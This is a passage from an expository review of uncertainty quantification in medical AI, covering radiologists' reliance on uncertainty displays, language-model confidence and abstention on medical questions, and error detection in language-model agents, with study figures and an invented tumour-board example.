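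The paper also gives a lower unaided sensitivity of 54.8%, apparently because it counts every uncertain answer as wrong. Letting the AI decide uncertain cases seems to raise sensitivity by 16 points from that baseline, instead of 3 points from the higher one. The table above uses the figures that match the reported recall rates.

Seeing the AI's output changed the readers' results very little. The AI alone had an AUROC of 85.9 according to the text and 88.1 according to a table, both higher than the 84.0 of readers who had seen its output. The readers in this study therefore probably relied on the AI too little. An uncertainty display should persuade clinicians to accept good advice as well as reduce automation bias.

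In the RSNA design, radiologists rely on their own judgment when the model is uncertain, whereas in this design the AI decides when the reader is uncertain. The two designs conflict when both the reader and the model are uncertain, and such a case needs a second radiologist or another test. Handing cases to the AI when the reader is uncertain also doesn't help when the reader confidently misses a cancer. The combined score can catch some of these misses, but it also leads to more recalls.

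### Does showing uncertainty make people more careful?

People may treat an uncertainty display as a reason to trust a model more, even when the display shows high uncertainty. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate apartment rents. The participants then saw a model's prediction and could revise their estimates. Some saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a narrow, wide, lopsided or double-peaked graph of the probability of each rent.

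A double-peaked graph might show that the rent is probably near $2,000 or near $2,500, with little chance of the model's prediction of $2,250, so a careful reader would not move towards that prediction. Yet participants who saw wide or double-peaked graphs ended up at least as close to the model's prediction as those who saw no graph. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), but the published version of *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, with 190 participants, also found that showing the graphs reduced disagreement with the model.

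The experiment measured agreement with the model but could not measure accuracy, because McGrath and colleagues treated the model's prediction as the true rent when they awarded bonuses. Renting an apartment is also very different from reading a scan. Still, the result is a reason to worry that a graph can make a prediction more persuasive without making people more careful.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) found a similar rise in trust when nine physicians assessed AI outlines on MRI scans with and without uncertainty information. With it, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and the time per review fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Residents' trust rose most, from 2.8 to 3.7. None of these measures shows whether the physicians caught more errors, and automation bias would also produce faster reviews and more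 trust.

Uncertainty maps had less consistent effects when Rogowski and colleagues gave four oncologists automatic prostate contours to correct. As a group, the oncologists were slightly less confident in their final contours when they had the map, although one became more confident. The automatic and corrected contours overlapped almost completely, with average Dice scores of 0.97 to 0.99, so the map had few large errors to reveal. The feedback also included a concern that inexperienced oncologists might hesitate to correct a contour outside the coloured area.

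People sometimes largely ignore an AI's confidence, but the results are mixed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. The quality of its explanation substantially affected how much the confidence mattered. The paper also cites earlier medical research in which AI assistance improved diagnostic accuracy more with confidence scores than without them.

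### Which display to use

The evidence favours a small number of categories, each linked to an action, over a bare number or a detailed graph. The RSNA study is the most direct support, although it compared the three zones only with standard AI, not with other ways of showing uncertainty. The preference also fits *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which radiologists asked for guidance they could act on without a cluttered screen.

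An uncertainty score on its own is easy to misread. In the Dutch screening study, the cancer that the hybrid workflow would have missed had an uncertainty of 0.57, which sounds high but counted as confident. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* proposes showing the score next to the range seen in the training data. This would help clinicians who want more detail than a category gives, and it could show when a case is near the edge of its category.

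The timing of the display also matters. Kim and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for a provisional diagnosis before they see the AI's output, hiding the zone until they request it, or adding a short delay. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that such measures reduce over-reliance. They don't fully prevent it, since the pathology experts read every image first and still gave up some correct answers. They may also reduce the benefit of good advice, as Ahmadinejad and colleagues' readers gained little from the AI after committing to an answer.

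An uncertainty display cannot warn radiologists about mistakes the model makes with low uncertainty, and a "reliable" label could make those mistakes harder to catch. A hospital should test its display on cases that include confident errors, and count how many of those errors clinicians correct with and without the label. Hall quotes an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly check its AI on a separate set of representative cases. She warns that a software update to the AI or the mammography machine can change the AI's performance without experienced radiologists noticing.

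## Language models answering medical questions: confidence, agreement and abstention

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer medical questions in text. A hospital can refer uncertain questions to a clinician, as it does with uncertain images. For language models, researchers call this abstention.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A lung-cancer classifier picks one of a few fixed classes, but a written answer can take countless forms, many of which mean the same thing.

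Uncertainty scores for a single answer come from three sources, each with a rough counterpart in imaging.

| Score | How to get it | Closest imaging method | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the softmax probability of the answer | Softmax confidence | Depends on wording as well as meaning |
| Agreement | Ask the question several times and compare the answers | Dropout or an ensemble | The weights are the same in every run |
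| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | Evidential learning | The number is itself generated text |

### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are easiest to use with multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from oral medicine. The prompt describes a patient, lists squamous cell carcinoma as option 1 and two benign conditions as options 2 and 3, and asks for only the number. The probability of the token "1" is the model's confidence that the patient has cancer.

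*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested token probability on nine models available in 2024, using 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability and 0.51 to 0.70 for the models' stated confidence. GPT-4o had the highest AUROC on both measures. It was right on 98% of the questions where its token probability exceeded the best threshold and on 66% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 89%, which implies that it would answer about 72% of the questions if it abstained below that threshold. The researchers appear to have chosen the threshold on the same questions, so the results would probably be slightly worse on new ones.

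Token probabilities are often unavailable for the strongest models. Bentegeac and colleagues could not test Claude or Gemini because the models' developers did not provide them at the time. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, report that OpenAI does not provide them for its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Even when available, the probabilities are harder to interpret after such reasoning. Once a model has written "so the diagnosis must be C", the token "C" will have a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

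### Agreement in meaning

The probability a model gives a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give an answer a probability of only 0.35, even if every likely alternative means the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found almost no correlation between the raw entropy of a model's words and the uncertainty it was meant to measure.

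Semantic entropy addresses this by comparing meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and used another language model to group them. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the score is the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

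where p is the share of answers in each group. One of their examples is the question of what sotorasib, a cancer drug, targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutated protein, but a model sometimes answered KRAS G12D. The table uses invented counts for ten answers, all worded differently.

| What the ten answers mean | Entropy if each wording counts separately (bits) | Semantic entropy (bits) |
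|---|---|---|
| All say G12C | 3.32 | 0 |
| Seven say G12C, three say G12D | 3.32 | 0.88 |
| All say G12D | 3.32 | 0 |

Counting wordings gives the same score in every case. Semantic entropy identifies the mixed answers but misses the last case, in which the model is consistently wrong.

The grouping also requires judgement. "KRAS G12C" implies "KRAS" but not the reverse, so the shorter answer would form its own group and raise the entropy. Whether the two answers should be counted as different depends on the question. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same problem when some answers gave a full date and others only the year.

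Semantic entropy detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including life-science questions, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The models were early ones, such as Llama 2, and the method requires generating ten answers per question and comparing them. Other versions need less computation. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes one that estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal values in a single run. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026) group answers by the distance between their embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, with little loss of performance.

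Resampling only loosely resembles Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble, because every run uses the same complete set of weights and only the wording and reasoning vary. If the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.7, the model will choose it in about 70% of runs, so resampling adds nothing to the token probability. When the model reasons first, resampling shows whether the answer depends on the line of reasoning it takes. But, like test-time augmentation, resampling cannot show what a model with different weights would answer. In the earlier split of uncertainty, semantic entropy corresponds to the entropy of one model and does not include disagreement between models. The model can therefore repeat a wrongly learned fact in every run.

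Agreement between repeated answers can also be a badly calibrated measure of confidence. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this measure and found that the best models tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident on problems where their accuracy was low. Smaller models were even more overconfident.

### Stated confidence

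A user can ask any chatbot how sure it is, without access to its probabilities or running it ten times. But as with evidential learning, training doesn't teach the model the right number, because ordinary text rarely shows how often answers like the model's are right.

Some recent models nevertheless give fairly well-calibrated confidence ratings. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical exams. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

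| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

The average error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Part of each figure is due to chance. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% confidence would still show an error of about 0.02 on average.

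*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found nearly constant confidence in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Across 318 cases, their confidence in their first diagnosis averaged 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 and hardly changed with how difficult dermatologists found the case (correlations of 0.05 to 0.18). As with the steady model in the earlier example, good calibration would not show that these confidence scores identify mistakes.

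Recalibration can reduce a model's calibration error without making its confidence useful for spotting mistakes. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's medical model, on colorectal tissue tiles. The model usually stated a confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 but was right only about 40% of the time. Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so the fitted temperature was 200, which pushed everything towards 0.5 and turned a confidence of 0.95 into 0.504. A more flexible correction reduced the calibration error, but the confidence still carried almost no information about which tiles the model had got wrong. On the same task, the confidence of the general-purpose Gemma-3 was modestly informative.

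Newer models are more accurate but can still be confidently wrong. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities exceeded its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points, depending on the medical question set. It stated a probability of at least 0.9 for 180 of its 237 errors (76%). Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, gave a probability that high for 48 of its 346 errors (14%), but this did not let it answer more questions at the same accuracy. When only answers with a probability of at least 0.9 were accepted, the three models tested answered 70% to 77% of the questions in PubMedQA, a set about medical research, and 12% to 14% of those answers were still wrong.

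Models of similar strength can differ widely in the confidence they state. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 123 non-medical questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer and was right on 83%, so a 90% threshold would have caught none of its errors. Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers and was right on 95% of them. Referring its other 26 answers for review would have caught 8 of its 13 errors.

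### Rewarding abstention

Training and testing often give a model no reason to abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for errors, any guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of c = 1, the model should answer only if p is above 50%, and with c = 49, only if p is above 98%. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that training with simple right-or-wrong rewards worsens calibration. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions and match people's preferences raises accuracy but also inflates confidence.

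*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 general-knowledge questions that penalises wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the latest ranking in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. GPT-6 Astra led an earlier ranking with a score of 44. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of questions and abstained on about 9%, so it guessed on more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

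Frequent abstention is not enough either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in the earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, at 1%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model does not get right, including those it declines to answer, so a model can keep the rate low by rarely answering.

### Offering an option to abstain

Machcha and colleagues built MedAbstain, a test of abstention on about 2,000 medical multiple-choice questions. Each question has four versions, with or without an option to abstain and with or without the fact most needed to answer it. The models tested included Llama, Phi, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and smaller versions of both.

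Larger models did not consistently abstain more when information was missing. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models on one of the two question sets. The models answered without examples or step-by-step reasoning. The accuracy figures are for complete questions with no option to abstain.

| Weights (billions) | Accuracy | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
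| 0.5 | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 9% | 12% |
| 3 | 36% | 19% | 26% |
| 7 | 45% | 37% | 45% |
| 14 | 54% | 14% | 21% |

Step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and the Qwen models' "thinking" mode slightly reduced abstention. The results tables list an abstention rate of exactly zero for all four GPT models in every setting, which may be due to how the researchers recorded the answers.

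Human reviewers judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of the 49 questions from which a fact had been removed. The Qwen models abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11. They may have failed partly because they were told in the prompt that one option was correct and asked to make their "best effort" to select it.

Machcha and colleagues also applied conformal prediction to the token probabilities, with a target coverage of 90%. GPT-4.1 answered 82% of one set of questions correctly, and its prediction sets averaged 1.9 options. Across models, adding an option to abstain enlarged the sets more than removing the key fact did. The researchers interpret this as greater uncertainty, but the extra option can enlarge a set by itself. In one setting, GPT-4o's sets grew from five options to six, so they contained every option both times.

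As with image classifiers, coverage alone does not make prediction sets useful. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two open-weight models. The sets met their coverage target in every setting but were informative only when the model was accurate. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error, but abstaining on uncertain questions helped substantially only for the more accurate model.

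### When the right answer is missing

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so any other choice was wrong. The table shows how five models responded.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence above 80% | Average stated confidence | Average token probability |
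|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 43% | 86% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 42% | 87% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 19% | 69% | Not available |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 76% | 100% | 66% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 16% | 83% | 97% | 28% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence was a better indicator of wrong answers. Its average confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69% when the correct answer was removed, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%. A hospital that compared only abstention rates would have preferred GPT-4o, even though it gave more than twice as many confident wrong answers as GPT-5.

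LLaMA's token probability averaged 28%, barely above the 25% that an even spread over four options would give, but its stated confidence was 97%. GPT-4o's token probability was as high as its stated confidence, so it was not a similar sign of overconfidence.

The test may exaggerate the failure to abstain, because the questions still contained all their clinical information but the correct answer was missing from the list. For a model that knew the correct answer, "none of the above" would have described the problem better than "insufficient information".

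In another experiment, the researchers kept the correct option and added warnings that the information might be incomplete. Confidence barely changed. The researchers call this a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the questions were the same and accuracy barely changed either, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

### When every answer agrees

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, examined whether the way a consensus forms can show when to abstain. They studied a system that writes eight answers to each question. If the answers differ, it searches medical texts and tries again, stopping when all eight agree or after eight rounds. They used Qwen3-8B as the main model and repeated the tests with Llama-3.1-8B and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B.

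On MedQA, a set of questions from US licensing exams, the first eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59%). They were wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). On a much harder set, the first eight answers agreed on 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

Slow agreement was a sign of likely error, with 58% of answers wrong when the system took until the fourth round to finish. The final vote usually doesn't show how long agreement took, because it is unanimous whether the system agreed at once or after several rounds. On MedQA, the final vote had an AUROC of 0.51 for detecting errors, compared with 0.696 for a score based on the record of all the rounds. But the entropy of the first eight answers alone reached 0.681, so a hospital could get most of the benefit without the rest of the record.

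That entropy is zero when the first eight answers agree, so these questions need a different check. One option is to compare the explanations, on the theory that answers based on real knowledge will have compatible reasons. Another is to challenge the consensus by having the system search for evidence that supports other options, then answer the question eight more times with that evidence provided.

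In the MedQA test with a neutral instruction, the challenge overturned 12.0% of the wrong consensus answers (about 12 of 100) and 3.6% of the correct ones (about 23). Counting how many of the eight answers changed gives a finer score. Combined with the comparison of explanations, this score had an AUROC of 0.685 for detecting errors among the unanimous answers. The probability of the generated text reached 0.680 without the extra work, and all three signals together reached 0.730.

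Wang and colleagues set a maximum error rate and tested thresholds on calibration questions to decide which unanimous answers to accept. Suppose the maximum is 15% and a threshold accepts 100 calibration answers, 5 of them wrong. If the true error rate were 15%, the probability of seeing 5 or fewer errors would be only 0.16%, so the threshold is probably safe. With 10 errors, the probability would be 10%, which is too high to rule out luck. The procedure uses a stricter standard when it tests more thresholds, and it assumes that future questions resemble the calibration questions.

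With a 15% limit on the error rate, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, or about 32% of all the questions, and got 9.0% of them wrong. Answering every unanimous question would also have met the limit, with 13.4% wrong. With more calibration questions, the procedure could also certify a 10% limit, but the system then answered only 22% of the unanimous questions, with 6.5% wrong. Larger models may be unanimously wrong less often, but a hospital would need to measure this on its own questions before relying on agreement.

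## Language-model agents: uncertainty over a sequence of actions

A language-model agent works through a task by taking actions, such as searching a patient's record, running another program or sending a message. After each action it receives an observation, such as the text of a report or a user's reply, and then chooses the next action. The full sequence of actions and observations is called a trajectory. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chain in which each action depends on everything that has happened so far. Success usually depends on the final result, so researchers label the whole trajectory a success or a failure.

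Suppose a patient's breast cancer has returned, and an agent prepares a summary for the tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on treatment. The table shows an invented run.

| Step | Action | Observation | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the record for biopsy reports | Two reports, from 2022 and 2026 | Yes |
| 2 | Open the 2022 report | HER2 score of 0 | Yes |
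| 3 | Look up treatment guidelines for that score | A list of drugs | Yes |
| 4 | Draft the summary | A consistent draft | Yes |
| 5 | Send it to the board | Confirmation | No |

The agent never opened the 2026 report, which gives a HER2 score of 2+, a borderline result that needs a further test. Its only mistake was at step 2. The later steps follow sensibly from what it read there, so any of them could get a high confidence score.

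### From single steps to the whole task

Even if an agent's confidence is calibrated at each step, its chance of completing a task depends on how errors at different steps are related. For example, a task might have 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, where any wrong step ruins the result. If errors are independent, the task succeeds 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the time. If they always occur together, so that the agent gets every step right or every step wrong, it succeeds 98% of the time. If no run has more than one error, it succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that states 98% confidence at every step is calibrated at each step in all three cases.

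Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a review of 120 papers with new experiments, give the formula for two steps:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the first and second steps are right, and r is the correlation between them. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 96% when r is 0 and 98% when r is 1. For longer tasks, the exact chance that every step is right is the product of each step's chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were. Developers rarely know these conditional chances.

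Overconfidence at each step makes the product of the agent's stated confidences too high, and positive correlation between steps makes it too low. In an experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence distorted the estimate by 0.468 and correlation by only 0.048. Correlation had a larger effect in a simulated household with tasks of up to 50 steps, where multiplying the steps' actual success rates predicted that 49% of runs would be free of errors after 20 steps, but 62% were. Real agents can also correct some of their mistakes, which none of these products accounts for.

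### Why a score at the last step comes too late

A low confidence score for step 5 cannot protect the patient if the hospital sees it only after the summary has gone out. A score calculated just before sending could still do so, but by then the agent's own draft supports the wrong HER2 result.

The household experiment shows that agents can go wrong early in a task. Lin and colleagues prompted two small models at every step for their confidence in the next action and their chance of completing the task. The simulator could calculate the shortest remaining route to the goal, so the researchers counted a step as an error if it made that route longer.

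| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Stated minus actual chance of success, steps 1–10 | −12 points | +30 points |
| Stated minus actual chance of success, steps 41–50 | +42 points | +83 points |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Stated confidence in that action | 86% | 84% |
| Tasks completed after an error | 10% | 8% |

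In about six out of ten runs with an error, the agent later recovered, meaning that the remaining route returned to its earlier length. Few of these runs succeeded, and Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent had used up. Harder tasks may also cause both more errors and more failures.

The agents' stated chance of success was a poor predictor of which runs would fail. Its AUROC for separating successful runs from failed ones was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama, compared with 0.76 and 0.77 for a model that used only the number of steps taken. Step count was predictive because failing runs tended to continue to the 50-step limit. On a question-answering task that took about three steps, stated confidence did slightly better than step count (0.59 against 0.56), but the difference could be due to chance. Developers should therefore check whether adding an agent's stated confidence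 to its step count improves the prediction.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for the older Qwen model tested on the same questions, but its calibration error was twice as large.

### Three kinds of score on finished runs

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether the three kinds of score used for single answers can separate successful agent runs from failed ones. They used five models (GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) and four datasets. One dataset has 200 tasks that test whether a model calls the right software functions over several turns. In the other three, the agent handles customer service for an airline (50 tasks), a retailer (114) and a telecoms company (114), while another language model plays the customer. Automatic checks decide whether a run succeeded, for example by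 comparing the airline's database at the end of the run with the correct one.

Each agent did every task once with randomness switched off, then three more times with some randomness to provide runs for comparison. The scores were meant to predict whether the first run had succeeded.

Bouchard and Chauhan calculated the token-probability scores using only the tokens of each action, leaving out any reasoning before it. This gives one score per turn, and they tried four rules for combining the scores: use the first turn's score, the average, the minimum or the last turn's score. If four turns score 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99, these rules give 0.95, 0.86, 0.60 and 0.99, respectively.

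The agreement scores compare the original run with the three repeats. One score divides the number of action types that two runs share by the number that appear in either. If the tumour-board agent searches, opens a report, looks up a guideline and sends the summary, and in a repeat it messages a pathologist instead of looking up the guideline, the runs share three of five action types and the score is 0.6. But this score ignores the details of each action, so two runs that differ only in whether they open the 2022 or the 2026 report would score 1. Another score avoids this problem by having a separate language model read both transcripts and decide whether the runs reached the same outcome. When the researchers checked its decisions against the retail and airline databases, 88% of the pairs it called equivalent were equivalent, and it found 93% of all equivalent pairs.

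For self-assessment, the model received the transcript up to its last action and judged whether it had succeeded. In one version, its confidence was the probability it assigned to the word "True". In the other, it answered yes or no and gave the probability that this answer was right, so a "no" with a probability of 0.8 counted as 0.2 confidence in success.

The table gives the AUROC for separating successful runs from failed ones. For each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the researchers took the best variant of each kind of score, then averaged the results.

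| Score | Variants | Extra runs | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement in actions | 4 | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement in final message | 1 | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement in outcome | 1 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

Picking the best variant after seeing the results favours scores with many variants. Token probabilities had twelve variants per combination, and the best of them still did worse than the single outcome score. Self-assessment did nearly as well as agreement in actions and needed only one extra question.

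No kind of score was reliable across all tasks and models. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest average token probability in any turn had an AUROC of 0.72 on the retail tasks and 0.24 on the telecoms tasks. A company that used this score to decide which telecoms runs to refer would have kept a higher share of failures than if it had referred runs at random. A plausible reason is that longer runs have more chances to include a low-confidence turn, and whether longer runs tend to fail depends on the task. The AUROC of self-assessment with the word "True" ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks, depending on the model. The outcome score's AUROC fell to 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on the telecoms tasks, where only 11% of runs succeeded. This score measures agreement between runs, so it can be high when an agent fails in the same way every time.

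The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% intervals typically extended 0.10 on either side of the AUROC, and 0.17 where there were fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clear for only one. The models were far weaker than the best available in 2026, so these figures may not hold for agents built on newer models.

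An earlier test by Oh and colleagues on the same retail and telecoms tasks also gave weak results for larger models. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, the AUROCs for token-based scores and stated confidence ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. Both studies scored only finished runs, so neither shows whether stopping an agent partway would have prevented any harm.

### Carrying uncertainty forward

Propagation methods aim to carry uncertainty from earlier steps into later ones. SAUP weights each step's uncertainty according to the situation, then combines the steps. UProp compares the agent's actions along several sampled paths to separate the current decision's own uncertainty from what it inherits from earlier decisions. Bouchard and Chauhan adapted SAUP to their customer-service runs and got an average AUROC of at most 0.43, compared with 0.53 for a score that used only the last turn. They lacked the data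 that the original method requires, so this is weak evidence against SAUP itself.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, argue that order is the wrong guide to which steps matter. Their method, RUPA, draws links between related steps, for example when an action repeats an earlier one, continues its reasoning or responds to an error message. In simplified form, the uncertainty that a step inherits is

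inherited uncertainty = Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where Pᵢ is the uncertainty of linked step i. The weight wᵢ depends on the kind of link and shrinks with the number of steps in between. Suppose the tumour-board agent is drafting its summary. The guideline search just before had an uncertainty of 0.1 and gets a weight of 0.3, while opening the old report had an uncertainty of 0.6 and gets a weight of 0.6. The draft inherits (0.03 + 0.36)/0.9 = 0.43, even if the model writes it without hesitation. RUPA adds this to the draft's own uncertainty. But if the agent was also sure at step 2, there is little doubt to pass on.

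The researchers tested RUPA on customer service, command-line work and general research tasks. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting failed runs.

| Model | Best of five other methods | RUPA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.608 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.761 | 0.780 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.842 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.694 | 0.718 |

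RUPA had the highest average AUROC for every model, but the gains were only 0.01 to 0.05. The choice of agent mattered much more, since RUPA's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 across agents. RUPA was not always best on individual benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-120B on customer service, it reached 0.577, while UProp reached 0.716. The links did contribute, because replacing them with random ones lowered the AUROC for MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.718 to 0.681.

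RUPA detected failures better than the other methods when given only the beginning of a run, which matters for stopping an agent in time. It also improved results when the agent proposed several actions at each step and took the one with the lowest uncertainty. On the command-line tasks, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 10.5% when it chose at random to 21.3%. The agent still failed nearly four times out of five, so the least uncertain action is not necessarily safe.

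### Ensembles and dropout

Training several large language models to form a deep ensemble is impractical. Lin and colleagues describe versions that need less compute because they train several small add-ons to one model. These ensembles can show whether different weights would lead to a different action, but they don't capture uncertainty from outside the model, such as an out-of-date record.

Repeating the run with the same model is the usual substitute, and Bouchard and Chauhan's results show that it can help. It takes more computation, since ten samples at each of 20 steps require 200 model outputs instead of 20. Some runs also can't be repeated safely because each repeat would send another message or change the record again. The tumour-board agent could repeat steps 1 to 4 on a copy of the record and leave out step 5. As with repeated answers to a single question, the same mistake can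 recur in every run, for example if the agent has learned to open the first report in a list.

Different language models in an ensemble can make the same errors, as imaging networks do. The problem is worse if the models exchange messages, because one confident, wrong message early on can produce a unanimous vote that is no more reliable than one model's answer.

Dropout transfers less well to agents. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot switch off the model's internal units. Even with full access, the passes soon stop being repeated measurements of the same case, because an agent that opens a different report in one pass receives different text from then on. In imaging, every pass uses the same tile. The developer could keep the agent's history fixed and repeat only the next action. Bouchard and Chauhan did this with sampling instead of dropout for one model on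 the airline tasks, and the AUROC reached only 0.588. The stability of the next action was therefore a weak predictor of whether the whole task would succeed.

### Prediction sets and unfamiliar cases

Conformal prediction needs a list of possible answers, but an agent's next action can be almost any text. KnowNo, a robot planner that Lin and colleagues describe, therefore first draws up a short list of candidate actions. The robot acts if the prediction set contains only one action and asks for help if it contains several. The same approach could suit a narrow choice in the tumour-board task, such as which of two reports to use.

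The guarantee weakens over a long task. If each of 20 steps has an error rate of 5%, the general upper limit on the chance of at least one error is 20 × 5% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. Lowering that limit to 5% requires an error rate of 0.25% per step and, by the rule given earlier, at least 399 calibration cases for each step. Exchangeability is also doubtful, because the agent's earlier actions determine the situations it meets later. A hospital could avoid both problems by calibrating one decision per patient, such as whether the finished draft needs review. Each past patient would then count as one case, but the agent, its tools and the mix of patients would have to stay the same.

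Distance-aware rejection is most promising at the start of a task. An agent built for breast cancer could refuse a patient with sarcoma before taking any action. Later, distance is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues point out that differently worded database queries can return the same result, and identical queries can return different results if the database has changed in between. Opening the 2022 report would probably look entirely familiar, since agents open such reports all the time, but it was a mistake given this patient's history. None of the experiments described here tested distance from the training data on an agent.

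### Thresholds that change with the step

Setting thresholds before testing is as important for agents as it was for Dolezal and colleagues' lung-cancer model, but one threshold may not suit a whole run. On the question-answering task, the Qwen model's stated chance of success was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, so a fixed threshold would stop too many good runs at early steps and let too many bad runs continue at later ones. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated all the steps together, the overall calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the overconfidence at late steps hardly changed.

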